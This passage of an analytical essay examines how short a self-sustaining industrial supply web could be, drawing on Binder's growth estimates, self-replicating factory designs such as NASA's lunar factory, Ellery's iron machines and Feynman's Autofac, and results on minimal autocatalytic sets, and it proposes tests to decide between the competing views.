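When *k* is 1 and the delay is six months, *g* is about 0.70. Doubling *k* raises *g* only to about 1.13, because delays hold back growth more when the economy is growing quickly. Shortening an economy's longest chains could therefore help it grow fast, even if the steps in them were cheap.

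### Removing what only people need

The third part of Binder's series lets the recipes change, but only to methods that exist or once existed. It also gives each sector its own delays. In the version with compressed construction times, robots build day and night, regulation causes no delay, and each job takes about as long as the fastest known example. Under these assumptions, today's recipes allow growth of 0.68 a year.

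Binder next removed the things that industry needs only because people work in it. A mining company that employs nobody doesn't have to buy lunches, run a payroll or rent offices. He went sector by sector, removing some entirely and keeping others. For things like trucks with cabs and factories with bathrooms, he took off a rough 10 per cent. The largest savings came from offices and other commercial buildings, followed by management and administrative services.

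The growth rate rose from 0.68 to 0.88, which Binder considers the most reliable improvement in this part. In the one-good formula, a rise of that size would require cutting the equipment needed per dollar of output by about 23 per cent. People therefore account for a substantial share of industry's costs, though far from most of them.

Removing offices or truck cabs changes what industry is required to provide rather than removing historical excess. The number of distinct inputs might fall by much more or much less than cost does. Removing offices could eliminate whole lines of business, such as office furniture and payroll software, whereas removing the cab from a truck leaves most of the truck's supply web in place.

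In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes roughly 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of this gap through better management and technology, and attributes the rest to factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. The gap is a problem for the claim that competition has pushed existing methods close to the best possible, since many plants survive far behind the leaders in their industry. But it is a gap in output per unit of input, and the average plant could well have the same steps as the best one and run them badly.

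Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. At today's interest rates, it makes sense to build a machine that lasts 30 years. In an economy that doubles every year, the machine would be a tiny fraction of the capital stock long before it wore out, so a cheaper one with a shorter life would be better. Binder's upper estimates for this saving are weak evidence because they came from the AI model Claude's judgement of each type of equipment, not from measurements.

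### Recipes from 1947

The American tables go back to 1947, so Binder could also calculate how fast earlier economies could have grown if their labour had been free. He found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. It fell by a similar amount when he removed from each year's figures the things that only people need, so the growth of office work doesn't explain the decline.

He then let the model combine recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. In his analogy, each year's economy is an island with its own methods. The islands can trade goods that have stayed much the same, such as electricity and aluminium. Each has to supply its own construction and business services, because these have changed too much to compare. A 1972 aluminium smelter therefore uses buildings and legal services from 1972. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to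 the others.

Binder judged 97 of the 398 sectors comparable with at least one of the earlier tables. He sorted them into three groups by how far he trusted the comparison. For the most trusted group, he could compare physical amounts, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The second group also had physical amounts, but the products had changed somewhat. For the third, he had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, mostly between 1987 and 2017. He then used the model to find the combination of recipes that allowed the fastest growth.

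| Recipes allowed (emergency use, compressed construction times) | Maximum growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Those of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Those of 2017, without what only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus older recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older recipes for all 97 goods, plus better management and less durable equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

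The model took most heavy industrial materials from the oldest tables and most machinery from 1987. The machinery result is weak evidence of when machinery was made best, because the earlier tables often lack comparable categories.

Binder is less sure of the higher figures because they rely on the weaker comparisons. He also doesn't know whether the gap between good and average plants was the same in earlier decades, and he didn't recalculate the effects of poorer ores for the new mix of recipes. On the other hand, a freer mixture might do better, because each recipe has to use suppliers from its own year for everything the islands can't trade.

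### Why the older recipes do better

The maximum growth rate has halved in 70 years, and the economy now needs more equipment for each dollar of output. This looks like what the accumulation view predicts, an economy weighed down by layers of machinery, but Binder attributes the extra equipment to manufacturers replacing workers with machines because workers became expensive. He contrasts a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five and needs far more machinery.

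The choice between the old mill and the new one depends on wages. Suppose the old mill has $10 million of equipment and the new one has $30 million, a worker costs $70,000 a year, and equipment costs a tenth of its value each year. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage.

| Yearly cost (equipment figures invented) | 1947 mill | 2017 mill |
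|---|---|---|
| With human workers | $4.50 million | $3.35 million |
| With robots at 8 per cent of the wage | $1.28 million | $3.03 million |

The new mill is cheaper with human workers, but the old one is cheaper with robots. A designer who knew nothing of the past but had to pay 2017 wages would choose the new mill, so its extra machinery is a response to prices rather than a historical accident.

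The economists Jones and Tonetti provide independent evidence that this kind of replacement drove most of the change. They calculated that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but machines and workers had kept improving at their historical rates, productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower.

Some of the extra equipment could still be left over from history. The tables list both a machine that replaces ten workers and a machine that does nothing useful as dollars of capital, so the totals don't show how much there is of each. To find out, an engineer would have to compare the old and new plants operation by operation.

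Such a comparison could easily favour the newer plant. In 1947, a steelworks poured steel into ingots, reheated them and rolled them into slabs. A modern works with a continuous caster casts slabs directly. If Binder's model selects the older recipe because it ties up less capital, it may be selecting the one with more steps.

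## Whole industries designed from scratch on paper

Binder's older recipes all come from industrial plants that people once ran. Other engineers have ignored existing plants and asked how few materials and machines would be enough if somebody started again from soil and sunlight. Most of them were designing for the Moon or a desert, where nobody could order spare parts. Their designs are the closest we have to what a superintelligence might build if it started from scratch.

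### Closure by mass and by kind

The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a sea of spare parts that picks out the ones it needs and assembles a copy of itself. The machine can be simple because it does not have to make the parts. In an extreme case from a 1980 NASA summer study, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that lacks only the fuse (Freitas and Gilbreath, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982).

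A self-reproducing system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. Measuring by mass can give a very different share from counting kinds of part. Suppose a 100 kg machine has 200 kinds of part and can make all but 40 of them, which are small parts such as chips, bearings and sensors weighing 2 kg in total (invented figures). Its closure is 98 per cent by mass but 80 per cent by kinds. Neither figure measures how much of the supply web the machine covers, because chips alone take so many process steps that making the missing 2 kg could require more operations than making the other 98 kg.

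Engineers call the parts that still have to be imported "vitamin parts". Studies of space manufacturing from the late 1970s estimated that closure, the share that doesn't have to be imported, could reach 90 to 96 per cent, but only for factories that didn't have to copy themselves.

Making the remaining parts on site can lengthen the parts list, because a machine that makes bearings has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the condition for the list to end: each part must require, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is *m* and the list starts with N parts, it grows to

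N + N*m* + N*m*² + … = N/(1 − *m*)

A list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 if *m* is 0.5, to 10,000 if *m* is 0.9, and to 100,000 if *m* is 0.99. In practice *m* should fall as the list grows, since a lathe added for one part can make many others. The list must end somewhere, because human industry makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Zachary say nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

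Raw materials cause a similar difficulty. The NASA team measured it with the extraction ratio, R, the kilograms of soil that a factory has to process for each kilogram of product. For a single element *n*,

Rₙ = Oₙ/(EₙIₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the process recovers. A factory that takes every element it needs from the same load of soil has to process enough for the scarcest one, so its overall R is the largest of the Rₙ.

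Lunar soil contains about 13.2 per cent iron and 14.4 parts per million of copper. At the 93 per cent recovery that the team assumed, a machine that is 98 per cent iron and 2 per cent copper needs about 8 kg of soil per kilogram of machine for its iron and about 1,490 kg for its copper. Going from 98 per cent closure to 100 per cent therefore multiplies the digging by nearly 190. If the designer replaces the copper with aluminium, 8 kg of soil per kilogram of machine is enough for both metals.

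The team's results follow this pattern. For complete closure, a factory containing 84 elements in the proportions American industry uses would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram. A 28-element version would need 1,631 kg, and one with 18 specially chosen elements would need only 45 kg. All three passed 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kg.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 18-element factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed" landed on the Moon. Robots would pave a disc 120 metres across with slabs made from melted rock, put up a roof of solar cells, and dig about 4,000 tonnes of soil a year. A chemical plant would dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid and separate out the metals and silicon. Other machines would cast and cut parts, make electronics, and assemble them into another 100 tonnes of factory each year. If each machine helped build others as soon as it was finished, the doubling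 time would fall from a year to about eight months.

To compile the list of materials, the team started with what the machines would be made of and added the chemicals needed to extract it. They then kept adding whatever was needed to make those chemicals until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral, and 11 other process chemicals.

A short list of materials can still require many operations. The factory would need only traces of boron, for its electronics. To get pure boron from a calcium borate, it would have to treat the mineral with sodium carbonate, convert it to boric oxide in two steps, reduce the oxide with magnesium, wash the product, react it with chlorine, and reduce the chloride with hydrogen on a hot filament. These seven operations, which don't include mining or making the reagents, would supply a material that hardly affects closure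 by mass. The team also couldn't specify how to concentrate the ore, because nobody knew enough about boron deposits on the Moon.

The team started by assuming the seed's mass and doubling time. Freitas and Zachary explain that 100 tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed and lay between earlier estimates. The team then estimated the masses of the subsystems, which added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so the assumed mass was at least plausible. The whole fabrication sector, including electronics, would weigh at most about 20 tonnes. But the team had no complete parts list. Freitas and Gilbreath say that rigorously demonstrating closure would require a breakdown of every machine by element, which was beyond the scope of the study.

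The factory also depended on machine intelligence that didn't exist in 1980. For example, its mining robots had to interpret shadows and judge which route was safe. This part of the plan has since become much more credible. Better AI would help to control a boron plant, but it wouldn't remove the need to build one.

### Ten elements from desert soil

In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system of small robots for a desert. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe how the robots would scrape up topsoil and separate its ten most common elements by heating it with carbon at up to 2,300°C. The robots would run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks and turn the elements into solar panels and more robots. The colony would double every three to six months.

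Because the robots rely on common elements, they have to process little more soil than they use. The process chemicals consist of the same ten elements, so the chemistry is closed in that limited sense.

Lackner and Wendt's list of elements is the shortest in any of these designs, but they didn't show that it was enough. As Freitas and Merkle point out, they gave no composition for the robots, furnaces, crucibles or heat sensors, or for the plant that would make the chips. They admitted that hydrogen would very likely leak from equipment at 1,800°C, and in the Earth's atmosphere it could explode. According to Discover's *Robot Build Thyself*, the ovens would also produce aluminium, which nobody yet smelts with carbon commercially.

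### Iron machines and vacuum tubes

The engineer Alex Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, proposed a lunar system in 2016 that uses iron for nearly everything. Hydrogen at 900°C removes oxygen from ilmenite, a lunar mineral:

FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

Splitting the water with electricity recovers the hydrogen. Adding tungsten to the iron makes steel for cutting tools, adding silicon makes steel for motor cores, and adding nickel and cobalt makes an alloy for wires. The nickel and cobalt would come from the remains of asteroids that hit the Moon. Ellery treats the electric motor as the central component, because a workshop that can make motors can also build lathes, drills, pumps and vehicles.

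Ellery rules out making chips. A chip plant costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 complex processes, which he considers totally infeasible in a self-replicating system. Vacuum tubes would replace transistors, and simple circuits that imitate neurons would replace general-purpose computers. He built a circuit with two of these artificial neurons, and it steered a small robot around obstacles.

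This choice removes what is probably the longest supply chain, along with nearly all the computing power. Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking computer, had 2,400 tubes, while a modern chip can have billions of transistors. If each tube used one watt to heat its cathode (a round figure), replacing a billion transistors with tubes would take a gigawatt just to heat the cathodes. Ellery's system might run a machine shop, but not anything like today's AI models.

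He accepts low performance elsewhere too. The generators would turn perhaps 10 per cent of their heat into electricity, and the light sensors would use selenium, a material from Victorian experiments. Carbon is scarce on the Moon, so he reserves plastic mainly for insulation and chooses silicone, which needs less carbon than most plastics. Making silicone still takes five successive reactions, which turn methane into a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then methanol, chloromethane, a chlorosilane and finally silicone.

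The chlorine and sodium would come from Earth as salt. The system would recycle them, so it would need little salt, but each new copy would need its own supply. Ellery regards this as a safety measure, since people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding salt. By 2016 he had built working motors but had not yet printed a complete motor. He was confident that self-replicating machines were within reach.

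### A machine shop in a shed

Carl Feynman, also an engineer, makes the problem easier by importing whatever is hard to make. His "Autofac" is a metal shed about a metre across, containing robot arms and machine tools a fifth of the usual size. An AI in a distant data centre controls them. Someone feeds in about 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac builds a copy of itself.

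Feynman estimates that this would take about five weeks. A machinist would need about a year to build all the machines in an ordinary machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size, moving at the same speed, finish each movement in a fifth of the time. Robots don't rest, which makes them four times faster, but he doubles the time because they are clumsy:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 year

At that rate, one shed would become about a billion in three years.

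The materials the shed needs are, by weight, 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including copper wire, grinding wheels and all the electronics. Feynman got these shares by scaling down the American economy, not by adding up a list of parts. Once later sheds had built wind turbines and steelworks, each new shed would need only about a kilogram of imported parts. A billion sheds would still need about a million tonnes of parts from the ordinary economy. Feynman says the smallest system that can physically reproduce itself is the whole economy.

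One reader objected that Feynman had badly underestimated how much of the work goes into the imported parts. Another pointed out that machine shops constantly wear out their cutting tools, which are now made of carbide. Feynman replied that the shed could use steel tools, as shops did a century ago, and soften, recut and reharden them when they got blunt. But the steel for such tools needs uncommon metals. A third objection was that manufacturers chose carbide and moulded plastic because they are cheaper overall. If so, using fewer kinds of input means more work for each product.

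### A solar power system that lasts one year

In the fourth part of his series, Binder also stops relying on existing recipes and designs a solar power system for the fastest possible growth. He calculates its energy payback time, which is how long the system takes to produce the energy used to build it.

His version with storage and 1,000 km of transmission line takes 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt of average output. The panels account for 0.15 of this, the cables, converters and transmission line for 0.57, and the batteries for 0.17. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is

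0.90 ÷ 0.0864 ≈ 10 days

Today's silicon panels take about a year.

Most of the gain comes from using less material. Binder's panel is a plastic film unrolled across the ground and held down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The light-absorbing layers are half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates the energy used to make the panel alone in a little over a day.

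It can be this thin because it has to last only one year instead of 25. As with the less durable machines in Binder's earlier estimates, the short life suits an economy that doubles every few months. Over its whole life, a conventional panel returns about 25 times the energy put into it, and Binder's complete system returns about 35 times. The main advantage of Binder's system is that it returns the energy sooner.

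The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Binder's limit on growth comes to

*g*(T + *g*S) = 1

where *g* is the growth rate, T is the payback time of 10.4 days, and S measures the energy tied up in factories. Each process contributes to S its own part of the payback time, multiplied by the time its equipment takes to handle as much energy as went into building that equipment. Aluminium smelting, for example, accounts for about 3 days of the payback time, and a smelting cell takes about 16 days to handle its own energy, so it adds about 46 to S. The total is 154. The equation then gives a growth rate of about 5.4 per cent a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for manufacturing and construction delays raises this to 16 days.

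None of this makes the supply web shorter. The panel has 16 layers, and Binder lists 36 processes for building the system. A layer a tenth as thick takes a tenth of the material but still needs a machine to deposit it. Some of the technology is also unproven. Nobody makes this kind of solar cell at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder relied on the AI model Claude to estimate the size of the factories.

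The two-week figure is only a limit that energy sets on growth. Other industries could be slower, and Binder says that chips, robots and vehicles need much longer supply chains, which are harder to analyse from first principles. In his own figures, even the simple silicon switches in the power converters account for about 1 per cent of the system's payback time but 11 per cent of S, because chip plants take so much energy to build for the energy they handle. The processors an AI runs on are far more demanding to make than these switches.

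### Close to the energy limit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn an ore into a metal. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice this minimum, and the ratio has barely changed in decades despite sustained efforts to lower it. This supports the claim that competition removes waste, at least for an input as expensive as a smelter's energy.

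Energy use within a factor of two of the thermodynamic minimum doesn't show that the number of steps is also within a factor of two of its minimum. The thermodynamic minimum depends only on the starting materials and the product, not on how many steps the process takes. In an invented example, the minimum for some metal is 10 megajoules per kilogram, and a plant uses 18 in its furnace and 2 in fifty small operations, such as rinsing and sorting. The plant uses twice the minimum. If all fifty operations were unnecessary, removing them would save only a tenth of the energy.

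Saving energy can add production steps, as it did when Haber-Bosch replaced the arc process. Binder notes that getting closer to the minimum energy use usually takes more sophisticated equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat.

### How much of the simplicity is omission

Nobody has built any of these systems, so none yet puts an upper limit on the minimum complexity of its task. Designs also tend to grow when engineers work out the details, as the schemes for smelting aluminium with carbon did. The NASA factory would probably grow too if somebody wrote out its parts list.

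Fast doubling isn't evidence of a short supply web either, since Binder's earlier estimates gave about a year with today's recipes.

Feynman's shed looks simple mostly because of what it leaves out. Suppose the steel, castings and tools take 200 operations and the electronics take 1,200 (invented figures). A shed that imports its electronics then looks 86 per cent simpler than one that makes them, although nobody has found a shorter way of making anything. Ellery avoids the need for chips by asking for much less computing, which is a change in requirements. Lackner and Wendt did not describe the chip plant.

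The NASA factory is harder to dismiss, because the team included electronics in the design and traced the chemicals back to the soil. It suggests that an industrial base could use 18 elements instead of 84. That would greatly reduce the number of distinct inputs, though the effect on the number of steps is unknown.

But history may not explain the other 66 elements. American industry uses them to make everything from medicines to jet engines, while the seed only has to make more of itself. A large economy also has reason to use more materials than a small one. If a special alloy saves $10 on each machine and its plant costs $1 million, the plant is worth building in an economy that makes a million machines but not in one that makes 1,000. The NASA team expected its factory to develop this way. The list of 18 elements was for the growth phase, and a full-grown factory could add equipment to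 recover others, such as the platinum metals.

So a designer who started from scratch and wanted to keep costs low would probably also end up using many materials once the economy was large. One who wanted the smallest industrial base that could survive on its own would use far fewer and accept worse machines.

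## Tests that could separate the two views

Finding a shorter process that works would prove that a longer one has surplus steps. Binder writes in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* that producers still make titanium by an energy-intensive process "because every attempt to replace it has failed". No number of such failures can prove that the process has no surplus steps, because a shorter one may still exist.

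Two methods can partly overcome this asymmetry. Given a finite list of known processes, a computer can sometimes prove that no shorter combination of them will work. Engineers can also try to shorten many processes chosen at random, and their results would show how often similar engineers can find a shortcut, though not how often one exists.

### The fewest recipes that can sustain themselves

Given a list of every known recipe with its inputs and equipment, the smallest self-sustaining industry would be the smallest set of recipes in which every input and piece of equipment is either raw or made within the set. Suppose, for example, that ore, coal and hides are raw, and that steelmaking needs a blast of air from either a fan or bellows.

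| Recipe | Inputs | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Steel | Ore, coal | Fan or bellows |
| 2. Tools | Steel | Tools |
| 3. Fan | Steel | Tools |
| 4. Leather | Hides | Tools |
| 5. Bellows | Leather | Tools |

Recipes 1, 2 and 3 form a set that can sustain itself once someone supplies the first tools, and so do recipes 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each set needs all its recipes, because steelmaking would eventually stop if any were missing. Yet the bellows set (1, 2, 4 and 5) has one more recipe than the other.

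Suppose a workshop uses all five recipes and an engineer tries to remove them one at a time. If the engineer removes the fan first, the workshop needs all four remaining recipes. If the engineer removes leather first, the bellows recipe becomes useless and can be removed too, which leaves three.

In *Minimal autocatalytic networks*, Steel, Hordijk and Smith (2013) studied the same problem in chemistry because it bears on the origin of life. They looked for sets of reactions that build everything from a few freely available molecules and also make their own catalysts. A catalyst corresponds to a machine, since a reaction needs it but doesn't use it up. They proved that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every list of reactions, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every combination is impractical, because 300 recipes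 can be combined in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways. Checking whether a proposed set sustains itself is quick, so here too it is much easier to confirm that a short design works than to show that none exists.

Steel and colleagues also pruned two large self-sustaining sets of reactions in a simulated chemistry, 1,000 times each, removing reactions in a different random order every time. For each set, one final size was by far the most common. But for one set, the smallest result had about 100 fewer reactions than the usual one, and even that might not be the minimum. Someone who saw only a few of these results could easily mistake the usual size for the minimum, and could make the same mistake with a few industrial histories that agree.

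The form-only view gets some support from *Algorithms for detecting and analysing autocatalytic sets* by Hordijk, Smith and Steel (2015). They randomly sampled 50,000 sets with no removable reaction from each simulated chemistry, and in most of the chemistries all 50,000 were different. From this they inferred, with 99 per cent confidence, that each of those chemistries had at least 250 million such sets. The sets averaged about 175 reactions, and any two shared roughly half of them. So many different designs can exist without a removable part, as the form-only view holds for industry. We don't know how far 175 is from the minimum. Both studies assigned catalysts to reactions at random, so we can't infer anything about real factories from their numbers.

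### What a computer can prove

NP-hardness is about the worst possible lists, and a real list may be easier. Steel, Hordijk and Xavier, in *Autocatalytic networks in biology*, describe a simplified setting in which fast methods exist. Röhl and Bockmayr (2017), in *A mixed-integer linear programming approach to the reduction of genome-scale metabolic networks*, gave an exact method for the reactions inside a cell. Their program minimises

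*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

where *aᵢ* is 1 if reaction *i* runs and 0 if it doesn't. The network must make each intermediate substance as fast as it uses it up, and must still do whatever the user specifies, such as letting the cell grow at 99 per cent of its maximum rate. When the program finishes, it has proved that no smaller network on the list meets these conditions. It can also find every other network of the same size. Analysts could use the same method on industrial recipes if they treated worn-out machines as another input.

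A quick lower bound can be useful. In the workshop example, removing either the steel recipe or the tools recipe stops everything, so any solution needs at least those two. Steel and colleagues get a lower bound for chemical sets in the same way. This bound can be lower than the true minimum, which is three in the workshop example.

A proof of this kind applies only to the recipes on the list, and nobody can list undiscovered ones. It also depends on the boundary between what a system makes and what it imports. *Minimal reaction sets for Escherichia coli metabolism under different growth requirements* (2001) calculates that a model of the bacterium needs 224 reactions to grow on glucose alone but only 122 in a specially designed medium. As with Feynman's shed, it needs fewer because it imports more.

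The definition of a minimal system also matters. Some chemists look for "cores", which only have to multiply their own members and can take their other inputs as given. Golnik, Gatter and colleagues (2026), in *Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis*, found up to 5,000 cores inside a single set of about 50 reactions, none of which could be removed without the set ceasing to sustain itself. Researchers studying industry would likewise have to state whether their factories start from ore or may buy purified metal.

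### From single processes to the whole web

Savings in single processes don't simply add up across a supply web. In an invented example, an economy makes three products from six materials. Each product takes eight final steps, and each material takes 20 upstream operations of its own, so the whole web has 3 × 8 + 6 × 20 = 144 operations. Three teams of engineers each redesign one product, halving both its final steps and its list of materials.

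| Product | Materials before | Materials after |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acid, ammonia, chlorine, hydrogen | Acid, chlorine |
| B | Ammonia, chlorine, hydrogen, solvent | Ammonia, solvent |
| C | Acid, hydrogen, nickel, solvent | Acid, nickel |

Only hydrogen disappears from the web, because each of the other five materials is still needed for at least one product. The total falls by 22 per cent, to 3 × 4 + 5 × 20 = 112 operations. If anything else in the economy still needed hydrogen, the total would fall by only 12 operations, or 8 per cent.

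If *n* products use a material and each redesign independently drops it with probability *p*, the material disappears with probability *pⁿ*. When *p* is one half, the chance is one in eight for a material used in three products and about one in a thousand for a material used in ten. Steel and sulphuric acid are used in so many products that they would survive almost any number of uncoordinated redesigns.

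A single substitution can save more operations. In the original web, only product C uses nickel. Suppose its engineers find that the acid they already use can do the same job, and they leave all eight final steps unchanged. The web loses the 20 operations that supplied nickel, more than the 12 final steps that all three teams saved together. If the nickel refinery was the only customer for some other chemical, that chemical's operations can be removed too, and so on up the branch. Counting only product C's final steps would show no saving.

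Designing everything together can therefore give a shorter web than shortening each part separately. Röhl and Bockmayr give the example of a small network that must work both with and without oxygen. Combining the smallest network for each condition gives seven reactions, but the smallest network that works in both has six. So even perfect redesigns of single processes would not reveal the minimum for the web. Researchers who test single processes should record every input of the old and new versions so that others can later calculate the effect on the web.

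### What each view predicts

Researchers could begin several kinds of test now. The thresholds in the table are suggestions, but both sides would need to agree on thresholds before the tests began.

| Test | Form-only view | Accumulation view |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign randomly chosen processes | Most lose less than a tenth of their steps | A typical process loses a third or more |
| Search databases of known reactions | The shortest routes are about as long as those in use | Many products have much shorter routes |
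| Audit plants step by step | Nearly every step meets a present need | Many steps exist because of constraints that have gone |
| Design an industry in full from raw materials | The design is about as long as today's web | The design is much shorter |

For the random redesigns, the organisers would pick processes at random from a register of all those used in a country's plants, because published redesigns overrepresent the easy cases. The organisers would set the product's specification, the boundary, the counting rule and limits on wasted material and energy before any engineer started. Without an energy limit, a process like the arc process for fixing nitrogen would count as a success. The engineers should then build pilot plants for a random selection of their designs, because steps removed on paper often turn out to be necessary with real materials.

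If engineers tried to shorten 30 randomly chosen processes by a third and failed every time, the organisers could say with 95 per cent confidence that these engineers would succeed with fewer than one process in ten. If the engineers could shorten a share *p* of all processes by that much, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 9.5 per cent.

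The organisers could learn how much the engineers were missing by including some processes that already have a shorter replacement. The old methyl acetate plant would suit engineers who had never heard of Eastman's column, but not a language model trained on text about it. To test such a model, the organisers might have to ask firms to share improvements they had kept secret.

### Searching known reactions

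A database search would take far fewer resources. *Assembly in Directed Hypergraphs* (Flamm, Merkle and Stadler, 2025) treats a collection of reactions as a map on which each link joins a group of starting substances to their products. A route may use a link only after it has reached every substance in the group. The paper shows how to find the best route by integer programming, the type of method that Röhl and Bockmayr use for cells.

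Their approach can minimise either the number of steps or a cost that allows for the material lost at each step. Researchers could run both searches for the same product and compare the results with the route that industry uses. Suppose the shortest route has 8 steps, the lowest-cost route has 13 and the one in use has 14. Cost would then explain five of the six extra steps, and at most one would look like a historical leftover. If the lowest-cost route also had 8 steps, all six extra steps would need some other explanation.

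A reaction that works in a laboratory may need a lot of washing and drying in an industrial plant, and databases often omit this, so chemists would have to test a random sample of the shorter routes. A search that finds no shorter route is weak evidence for the form-only view, because the database contains only known reactions.

### Auditing a plant

Auditors could also go through each step in an existing plant and ask what would go wrong without it, when it was added, and whether the original reason for it still holds. They would trace each step to a physical need, a past constraint or a regulation.

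Regulations are difficult to classify. A rule that limits mercury in wastewater protects people, so the treatment step it requires is part of the task. A rule that requires a test for an impurity that no longer occurs adds an unnecessary step, even though the plant can't legally skip it.

Steps that depend on one another would mislead auditors, just as they would mislead a firm that leaves out one step at a time. An auditor in the workshop that uses bellows would learn that raw hides rot and conclude that tanning meets a physical need, although a fan would make both tanning and the bellows unnecessary. Auditors should therefore record which other choices each step depends on. Even then they will probably underestimate the excess, because they can't tell that a step is avoidable if nobody has thought of the alternative.

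### Engineering studies with stated assumptions about AI

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but not about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, such as a self-copying interstellar probe, and state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. They would then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's solar power study.

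Such studies measure time or resources rather than the number of steps, so they would need some changes to bear on this dispute. A study would have to list every recipe down to the raw materials and hold performance at today's level. Binder's panels last one year, so a fair comparison would need a version that lasts 25 years. It would also help to design the same industry twice, once with recipes already in use and once with any that known physics allows. Comparing the two designs would show how much of the saving comes from rearranging what people already do.

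Epoch AI uses a version of the asymmetry to answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A study that assumes only expert-level AI can therefore show that a superintelligence could build a shorter industry, but it can't show that a superintelligence couldn't build one.

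The person who posted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This limitation matters less here, because the minimum complexity of an industry depends only on what is possible. A bigger worry is that paper designs leave things out. Epoch AI defends this kind of engineering with successes such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 argument that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, but concedes that it selected its examples and that including the failures might make the record look much worse.

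### How far a result should change someone's mind

Suppose that, on the form-only view, engineers have a 10 per cent chance of cutting a randomly chosen process by a third, and on the accumulation view a 40 per cent chance. (These likelihoods are purely illustrative, and neither side has committed itself to any.) A reader who thinks the two views equally likely learns that the engineers succeeded with three processes out of ten. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this result is on the accumulation view, is

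(0.4/0.1)³ × (0.6/0.9)⁷ ≈ 3.7

The probability of the accumulation view is now 3.7/4.7, or about 79 per cent. Two successes would have lowered it to 38 per cent, and none to about 2 per cent.

Those figures assume that the engineers find every shortcut that exists. The more shortcuts they miss, the weaker the evidence from their failures. If they find only half, the chances of success are 5 and 20 per cent, and ten failures lower the probability to 15 per cent instead of 2.

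Selective reporting weakens the evidence in a different way. Suppose that 90 per cent of successful redesigns get into print but only 10 per cent of failures do, and that the reader finds three published successes and one published failure. Treating these as a random sample gives a ratio of about 43 and a probability of 98 per cent. But with this much selection, half of all published cases would be successes even if the form-only view were true, against 86 per cent if the accumulation view were true. The correct ratio is

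(0.86/0.50)³ × (0.14/0.50) ≈ 1.4

which raises the probability only from 50 to 59 per cent.

Nobody knows what share of failures goes unpublished, so readers can't make this correction with confidence. The organisers of a random test could avoid the problem by publishing the full list of processes before the engineers began, so everyone could see which results were missing.
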